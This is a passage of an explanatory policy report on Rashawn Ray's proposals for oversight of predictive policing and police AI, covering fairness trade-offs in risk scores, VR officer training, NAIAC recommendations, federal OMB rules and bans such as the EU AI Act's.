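Statistics cannot determine what gap is tolerable, and the test is only as accurate as the records of who reoffended. If police wrongly arrest someone whom the tool rated high risk, the arrest will look like a correct prediction. Maps of likely crime locations would need a different measure, such as predicted patrols per actual crime in each neighbourhood.

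### Equal error rates or equal meaning

Ray does not say in what respect predictions should be similar. He could mean that error rates should be equal across groups, or that the same share of people labeled high-risk should reoffend in each group. A tool generally cannot meet both standards when measured reoffending rates differ between groups.

In a hypothetical example, groups A and B each have 100 people, and 50 people in group A and 20 in group B reoffend. A tool labels 80% of the reoffenders in each group high risk, and wrongly gives the same label to 20% of the others. In group A, it labels 40 reoffenders and 10 other people high risk, so the label is right 80% of the time. In group B, it labels 16 reoffenders and 16 other people high risk, so the label is right half the time.

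A tool's labels could mean the same in both groups, with, say, 60% of high-risk people and 10% of low-risk people reoffending. To match the groups' reoffending rates, the tool would have to label 80 people in group A high risk but only 20 in group B. It would then give a high-risk label to 32 of the 50 people in group A who do not reoffend, compared with 8 of 80 in group B.

| Tool | Group | People labelled high risk | High-risk people who reoffend | False positive rate |
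|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal error rates | A | 50 | 80% | 20% |
| Equal error rates | B | 32 | 50% | 20% |
| Equal meaning | A | 80 | 60% | 64% |
| Equal meaning | B | 20 | 60% | 10% |

The general relationship is:

false positive rate = c × p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v

Here c is the share of reoffenders whom the tool labels high-risk, p is the group's reoffending rate and v is the share of people labeled high-risk who reoffend. If c and v are the same for both groups but p differs, the false positive rates must differ too. The exception is a tool whose high-risk labels are never wrong, which no real tool achieves.

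More accurate software can reduce the conflict but not remove it. Better records might help more, because some of the difference in measured reoffending may come from heavier policing. Until records improve, lawmakers who adopt Ray's proposal will have to choose which measure matters most. If a tool can lead to someone's arrest or detention, there is a good case for prioritizing false positive rates, because those errors fall on people who would not have offended. If a score only decides who is offered help, missing people who need it may be the worse mistake.

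### Virtual reality training

Ray's fifth question for policymakers is whether police could use AI for training. His example is his own lab's virtual reality programme, in which officers wear a headset and deal with simulated traffic stops, domestic incidents, robberies and suspicious people. According to the Lab for Applied Social Science Research's *Virtual Reality Program with Police Officers*, the simulator recognises what officers say and uses machine learning to generate spoken replies. Ray told the webinar that characters also react to an officer's tone and distance, and may shout or swear.

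The researchers change a character's skin tone from Black to white, or white to Latino, while keeping the same voice. They vary gender similarly. If officers treat two otherwise identical characters differently, the researchers can attribute the difference to appearance.

*Using Virtual Reality to Improve Equity and Objectivity in Policing* (Ray, 2021), written testimony to the House, describes a typical traffic stop in a virtual reality lab. The officer has pulled over a car for doing 67 miles an hour in a 45 zone, and decides whether to check the driver's licence, whether to investigate further and how to end the stop. The lab records these decisions and how respectfully the officer speaks. It also tracks heart rate, eye movements, stress in the voice, body movement and how quickly the officer reaches for a replica gun. By the time of the testimony, the lab had worked with more than 2,000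 officers.

At the 2020 webinar, Ray described a group of officers who kept drawing their guns on the characters. The lab learned in interviews afterwards that they had worked the previous night, caught a 6 a.m. flight and had little food or sleep. It added sleep and shift work to its statistical model. Ray said this "explained away the race effect" and that the lab found no racial differences in officers' use of force.

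That result is surprising if officers met Black and white characters under the same conditions. Tired officers would then have faced both, so tiredness could not explain a gap in how officers treated them, though it could determine when bias appears. For example, if tired officers drew their guns on 30% of Black characters and 15% of white ones, while rested officers drew on 5% of each, sleep would matter a great deal, but the tired officers would still be biased. Ray did not give the figures or say how the lab assigned characters to officers, so we cannot tell which explanation is right.

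His account had changed by the following year. In written answers after the 2021 House hearing, he said his research showed that some officers had racial and gender biases, and that officers were more likely to stop, search and use force on Black drivers than white ones. The two statements may describe different studies. The traffic scenario in his testimony begins after the officer has stopped the car, so it could not show whom officers choose to stop. Ray called the programme "the answer" to disparities in policing in his testimony but included no results from it. He , likewise, gave no numbers with the webinar remark or the written answers that would allow a comparison.

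A simulator can show how officers react to a character's race under controlled conditions, and whether they improve with practice. It shows less about how they act on the street, where they face real danger and may not feel that researchers are watching. It also leaves out where commanders send patrols, the decision that place-based prediction influences. To find out whether the training works, researchers would need to compare the later stops, searches and use of force of trained officers with those of similar untrained officers.

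Evidence on other training suggests caution. The Council on Policing Reforms reports that implicit bias training can improve officers' knowledge but has not reduced disparities in enforcement. The council says virtual reality may show promise, but *From simulations to real-world operations*, a commentary optimistic about its use for police, calls it "understudied".

In 2021, Ray's lab joined three other universities in a partnership with Jigsaw, a Google unit that had built a police training platform called Trainer. Ray said it would "completely revolutionize police training", according to Maryland Today's *UMD, Google Unit Partner on Developing VR Training Platform for Police* (2021). But Jigsaw listed measuring Trainer's effectiveness among the partners' goals.

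Ray also suggested to the House subcommittee that departments use his programme in background checks on recruits. Departments could use recruits' scores for bias and "social dominance" to identify people more likely to use extreme force and weed out potential "bad apples". They would then be making predictions about named people whose jobs are at stake, and those predictions could be wrong more often for some groups than for others. This use of the programme would need the same scrutiny that Ray wants for other police technology.

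## What does Ray want settled before police adopt a tool?

Technology companies often let police use a new product in return for taking part in a trial. In his 2020 Brookings paper, Ray writes that many departments are short of money and are enticed by the chance to try "a shiny new toy." Police can therefore start using a product before anyone outside the company has checked it.

A police department usually has to justify new spending in its budget, but it may be able to accept a free trial without asking elected officials. By the time the company starts charging, officers may rely on the software, and the only evidence that it works may come from the company.

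Ray gives policymakers five questions to ask police and companies. One is about using AI to train officers, and the other four amount to conditions for adopting a tool.

### Public notice and a chance to respond

Ray first asks whether residents have heard about the technology and had a chance to comment. He doesn't think a town hall meeting or a church visit is enough. He says police should announce a tool before using it, through local media and by mail, email or social media, and that people should have a right to ask questions and make suggestions.

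Ray gives the example of San Diego, which installed street lights with sensors in 2016 and presented them as a way to save energy. Police later used the sensors to monitor traffic and pedestrians, record video and solve crimes. According to Ray, many residents objected less to the lights than to police using them without public consent, and three city council members asked for a moratorium. An announcement about energy-saving lights would not have warned anyone that police would use them, so a city would need to give new notice whenever a tool's purpose changes.

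Useful notice about a crime forecast would cover which crimes the software predicts, which records it uses and what officers will do in the places it flags. At a National Academies workshop, Andrea Headley warned that adopting such tools without community input could damage trust in government, not just in the police. She added that officials often undervalue residents' experience as evidence.

Ray wants the public to have a right to comment, but not a veto. He calls New York's Public Oversight of Police Technology (POST) Act a viable model. The city enacted it in July 2020, a few months after his paper appeared. New York police must publish a proposed policy 90 days before using a new surveillance technology and accept comments for 45 days. They can then use the technology even if most of the comments are hostile.

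### Safeguards and proof that a tool works

Ray's second question is how police will make sure that a tool works and that officers use it properly. He points to the Facial Recognition Technology Warrant Act, a bipartisan bill from 2019. It would have required police to get a judge's approval to use facial recognition for more than 72 hours, and limited each approval to 30 days. Congress would have received yearly counts of court orders, people observed and people misidentified. Ray supported the bill but said police could get around it by keeping each use under 72 hours or claiming that national security was at stake.

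A warrant would suit a personal risk score better than a map of likely crime locations. A judge can decide whether police have good reason to keep watching a named person, but a map affects everyone in an area, and police may suspect none of them. The yearly count of mistakes would be useful for both. A department with a list like Chicago's could report how many high-scoring people officers visited and how many of them were later involved in a shooting.

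### Racial impact statements and outside review

Some legislatures use racial impact statements to estimate how a bill would affect different racial groups before they vote on it. Ray wants companies to do something similar for their algorithms, and also to test statistically whether their predictions differ across groups.

Suppose a city is considering software that forecasts burglary. Mostly Black neighbourhoods have 30% of reported burglaries, but the software would send 50% of extra patrol time there. Those neighbourhoods would get about 2.3 times as much extra patrol time per reported burglary as the rest of the city. A racial impact statement would give the council that figure before it approved the software, and the company would have to explain the gap or fix it.

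A company has an interest in a favourable result, so Ray suggests that university research centres and think tanks do the studies. He also suggests that NIST, the federal standards agency, set up a panel to review them, much as outside reviewers do for academic journals. But an advisory panel could not stop police from using a product unless lawmakers gave it that power.

Ray cites two more bills from 2019 as steps in this direction. The Algorithmic Accountability Act would have required companies to check automated decision systems for bias. The Justice in Forensic Algorithms Act dealt with software that produces evidence for criminal trials, so it would not have covered patrol forecasts. Both lapsed in January 2021. Members of Congress have since reintroduced them, but neither has passed. The facial recognition bill also lapsed in January 2021. Of the four measures Ray recommended, only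 New York's became law.

### Privacy and penalties

Ray thinks consent is too weak a protection for privacy. An officer can tell someone that a body camera is recording, but nobody can foresee what software will reveal once it links that person's data from many sources. He wants people to know how long police will keep their data and for what purpose. He also thinks homeowners who share doorbell footage should be able to see what police took.

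He wrote this question with facial recognition and social media in mind. Predictive tools mostly use records that police already hold, so consent rarely comes up. A limit on how long police can use a record would matter more, because it would determine how long an arrest could raise someone's risk score.

Ray also wants penalties for police departments and companies that break the rules. He doesn't say how large they should be or who would impose them. Taxpayers would end up paying a fine on a police department, so suspending the department's use of the tool might work better.

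### The moratorium

Ray's proposed moratorium applies only to full-scale use, so police could still run pilots while researchers, perhaps from a university, studied the results. Companies could still offer free trials, but they would no longer be the only ones judging the results. A department could not expand a trial until the researchers finished their analysis.

Ray makes this proposal while discussing facial recognition, just after writing that AI "should not help make decisions in criminal cases" until it is more accurate. That wording would cover a risk score that leads to an arrest, but probably not a map that sends a patrol car down a particular street. His complaint about untested products applies equally to both.

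Ray does not say how accurate a tool must be or how long the moratorium should last. Without a standard set in advance, a company could demand full adoption after one good pilot, and opponents could always ask for another study. A single pilot may also be too small to detect racial bias, so several departments might have to pool their data.

### What the federal subcommittee recommended

The Law Enforcement Subcommittee took up many of these issues in 2024, but Ray's contribution is hard to find. NAIAC's *Meeting Minutes* (2024) for 5 April list him as "Not Present" when the subcommittee voted on field testing and annual reports. All six members present voted in favour. He is also not on the attendance list in NAIAC's *Meeting Minutes* (2024) for 22 February, when the full committee approved the proposals on use policies and inventories.

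The documents credit every subcommittee member, including Ray, with helping to prepare them. NAIAC's *National AI Advisory Committee* (2025) lists his assignment as the Officer Training working group, and he also wrote a paper on facial recognition with six others, *Discussing a Framework for the Responsible Use of Facial Recognition Technology* (2024). The recommendations are therefore weak evidence of what he thinks about crime forecasts.

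The subcommittee did not produce separate guidance on predictive policing either. In February 2024, NAIAC said a working group was preparing some, but by April that group was no longer among the five active ones. NIST's *NAIAC* (2025), which lists the committee's published work up to January 2025, includes no such guidance.

#### Field testing

NAIAC's *Field Testing of Law Enforcement AI Tools* (2024) is the advice closest to Ray's call for pilots. It contains a checklist for testing a tool in real police work before a department fully adopts it. The checklist covers risk scores and tools that help police allocate resources, the category in which the subcommittee placed crime forecasts.

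A department first describes what officers do without the tool, which gives researchers a baseline. It then chooses the strongest test it can manage. In ascending order of rigour, the main options are:

- comparing individual cases with similar ones handled without the tool,
- comparing results before and after the tool arrives,
- comparing that change with the change in a place without the tool,
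- introducing the tool in different areas at different times,
- assigning cases or officers to the tool at random,
- random assignment in which officers don't know whether a recommendation came from the tool.

The choice of comparison can greatly change a tool's estimated effect. Suppose burglaries in a city fall from 1,000 to 900 after police adopt a forecasting tool. A before-and-after comparison would suggest that the tool prevented 100 burglaries. If burglaries in a similar city without the tool fell from 1,000 to 920 over the same period, the better estimate is 20.

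Researchers also have to measure accuracy against something independent of the tool. For a crime forecast, that could mean burglaries reported by victims, but not arrests by patrols the software directed. The subcommittee also wants researchers to compare errors across demographic groups and look for disparities in officers' decisions, such as where they go and which crimes they investigate.

The checklist cites a study of the Miami police department's real-time crime centre, which found that the odds of solving a violent crime were 66% better with the centre's help. If police normally solved 40% of such cases, they would solve about 53% with that help. The study compared similar cases but did not randomly assign which ones got help, so some of the improvement may be due to other differences between the cases.

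A randomized field trial, the most rigorous test on the list, would leave some of Ray's concerns unanswered. PredPol's Los Angeles trial was randomized, but it could not rule out bias in the analysts' maps or track long-term changes in police records. A good field test would need a fair baseline and a long follow-up as well as random assignment.

The subcommittee wanted agencies to publish their plans and results even if they decided against the tool. It recommended federal money and research support for state and local police. Members had considered requiring local tests without funding them, but set that plan aside in April. Departments could therefore decline to test, and those with the weakest products would have the most reason to.

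#### Use policies, annual reports and inventories

NAIAC's *Require Public Use Policies for High-Risk AI* (2024) recommends that federal law enforcement agencies write a policy for each AI tool that could affect people's rights or safety. Each policy would state which crimes and purposes the tool is for, who may use it, what training they need, and how long the agency keeps the data. The recommendation covers much of what Ray wants the public to know, but doesn't give people a right to comment. An agency would have to publish the policy only if the tool belonged in its public inventory of AI uses.

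Members of the subcommittee came to think that an inventory alone gives too little information. Its chair, the law professor Jane Bambauer, told FedScoop that listing a tool "doesn't tell us much about the scope" of its use. NAIAC's *Require Public Summary Reporting on Use of High-Risk AI* (2024) therefore recommends annual reports on how often agencies use each tool and for what purpose. For tools that allocate police resources, the reports would also cover where agencies used them and what decisions followed. Such a report would have been useful in Plainfield, New Jersey, where officers seem to have ignored most of PredPol's forecasts.

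The reports would also include costs paid by grants or private donations. That could help with Ray's free-trial problem, since an agency could not leave out a tool just because it didn't pay for the tool from its own budget.

The subcommittee also wanted agencies to leave fewer tools out of their inventories. NAIAC's *Expand the AI Use Case Inventory* (2024) recommends that agencies withhold information only if releasing it would substantially undermine an investigation or put someone at risk. Disclosing that a tool exists would rarely do either. A companion recommendation would stop agencies from omitting high-risk tools just because they are common commercial products.

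An earlier draft called for "external review" of decisions to withhold information. NAIAC's members changed this to "oversight" to make clear that government officials would do the reviewing. The final text is weaker on this point than Ray's own proposals, which rely heavily on researchers outside government.

### What federal policy kept after 2025

The subcommittee had aimed most of its advice at the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets rules for how federal agencies use AI. In April 2025 the Trump administration replaced the Biden-era rules that the subcommittee had hoped to amend. OMB's replacement, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), tells agencies to remove unnecessary bureaucracy and adopt AI faster, but keeps the annual inventories and some safeguards.

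The Biden rules had separate categories for AI that affected rights and AI that affected safety. The new rules have a single "high-impact" category, which includes AI whose output is the basis for decisions about civil rights, civil liberties or privacy, according to ML Strategies (2025). Agencies must test such systems before using them, assess their effects and monitor them afterwards. If an agency can't reduce the risks enough, it must stop using the system.

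JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies* adds that agencies had 365 days, until April 2026, to document compliance. They can waive the requirements for a particular system, but they must disclose each waiver.

In its *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), OMB told agencies to include pilots and retired tools in their 2025 inventories, as well as tools in use. This would help outsiders spot a failed trial, but an inventory entry is much less informative than the full test results the subcommittee wanted published.

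Testing and impact assessments have therefore survived, which matches part of what Ray asked for. But the rules cover only federal agencies, and OMB states that they create no rights for the public. Chicago's list and PredPol were both tools for local police, so a resident who objected to a similar product today would have to rely on state or local law.

### Do disclosure and audits change what police do?

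Federal inventories show that police can easily satisfy a disclosure rule while disclosing little. The Justice Department's 2022 inventory listed one use of AI, an FBI system for analysing crime tips. It left out facial recognition, which the FBI had used in investigations for almost a decade. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, still found that the department had met the requirements. NAIAC explains that the department had classed the missing programmes as "sensitive", which nobody outside the department had to approve.

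Scrutiny may have helped the public learn more about which AI tools police use. Farhang Heydari, a law professor on the subcommittee, called the police inventories "quite thin" in FedScoop's *AI advisory committee wants law enforcement agencies to rethink use case inventory*. By then the FBI had disclosed its use of Rekognition, the Amazon software that Ray criticised in 2020. The disclosure does not show that the FBI changed how it used the software.

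Local oversight has sometimes had a more direct effect. Detroit police used facial recognition with little oversight until new rules in 2019 limited its use to still photographs in cases of violent crime and home invasion. Ray's Brookings paper recounts that some members of the city's civilian oversight committee still called the technology "techno-racism", but police kept using it. Chicago police shut down the Strategic Subject List while the inspector general was reviewing it, although their grant was also running out.

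These cases suggest that oversight can narrow or help end a tool's use, but they are too few to show how often it does. Oversight probably works best when someone has the power to stop police from using the tool. Ray's proposals for notice and outside review would not give anyone that power by themselves, so his call for penalties is more important than the one sentence he gave it suggests.

### Banning the tools instead

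Santa Cruz and Oakland banned predictive policing outright. A ban has some practical advantages over Ray's conditions. A small city may lack the money or data for a good trial, and with a ban it would not have to prove that a particular product was biased before refusing it. A ban also protects residents from any harm a pilot might cause.

But police in a city with a ban still have to decide where to send patrols. Nancy La Vigne, then director of the Justice Department's research institute, told a National Academies workshop in 2024 that police would keep using data to do so even without predictive algorithms. She thought it was important to set rules for how officers respond to a prediction. In the Baltimore simulation, ordinary hot spot maps also produced feedback loops, so a ban that covers only forecasting software could leave that problem in place.

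Companies can also change what they call their products. The law professor Andrew Ferguson told a National Academies workshop that the term "predictive policing" had fallen out of favour while "data-driven policing" remained popular, and he worried that the same problems could return in new AI tools. Lawmakers would therefore do better to define a ban by what a tool does.

The European Union's AI Act takes this approach. Since February 2025, it has banned AI that predicts, based solely on profiling or personality traits, whether someone will commit a crime. Police can still use AI to support a human assessment based on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to a crime. A personal score like Chicago's could be illegal if police relied on it alone, but the ban does not generally cover forecasts about places.

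This distinction makes sense, because a mistaken personal score can bring police to a particular person's door. There is a stronger case for banning such scores as grounds for arrest than for banning a carefully monitored trial of burglary forecasts. Ray's conditions, however, would put a patrol map and a list of future suspects through much the same process.

### Lighter rules

Another option is to give police more freedom and rely on common standards. The Council on Criminal Justice's *Council Launches National Task Force to Guide Integration and Oversight of AI* describes a task force of technology developers, police executives, civil rights advocates, formerly incarcerated people and others. Over 18 months, the task force plans to agree on principles for AI in criminal justice and turn them into standards that agencies can use when buying products.

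There is a reasonable argument for lighter limits on police. NAIAC warned that overly strict limits could make police miss opportunities to deter crime. Such limits might also push officers towards interrogations and consent-based searches, which carry their own risks to civil liberties. A long approval process could waste time if a tool only sorts paperwork.

Testing doesn't have to be a great burden, though. Bambauer told FedScoop that Miami police had found the process for studying their crime centre "wasn't onerous" and that the results gave them more confidence in the centre. Miami has a large department, and a small one might struggle without the federal support the subcommittee recommended.

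Shared standards could help such a department because it would not have to write its own. But purchasing standards may do little about the free trials that worried Ray, unless departments also apply them to software they haven't paid for.
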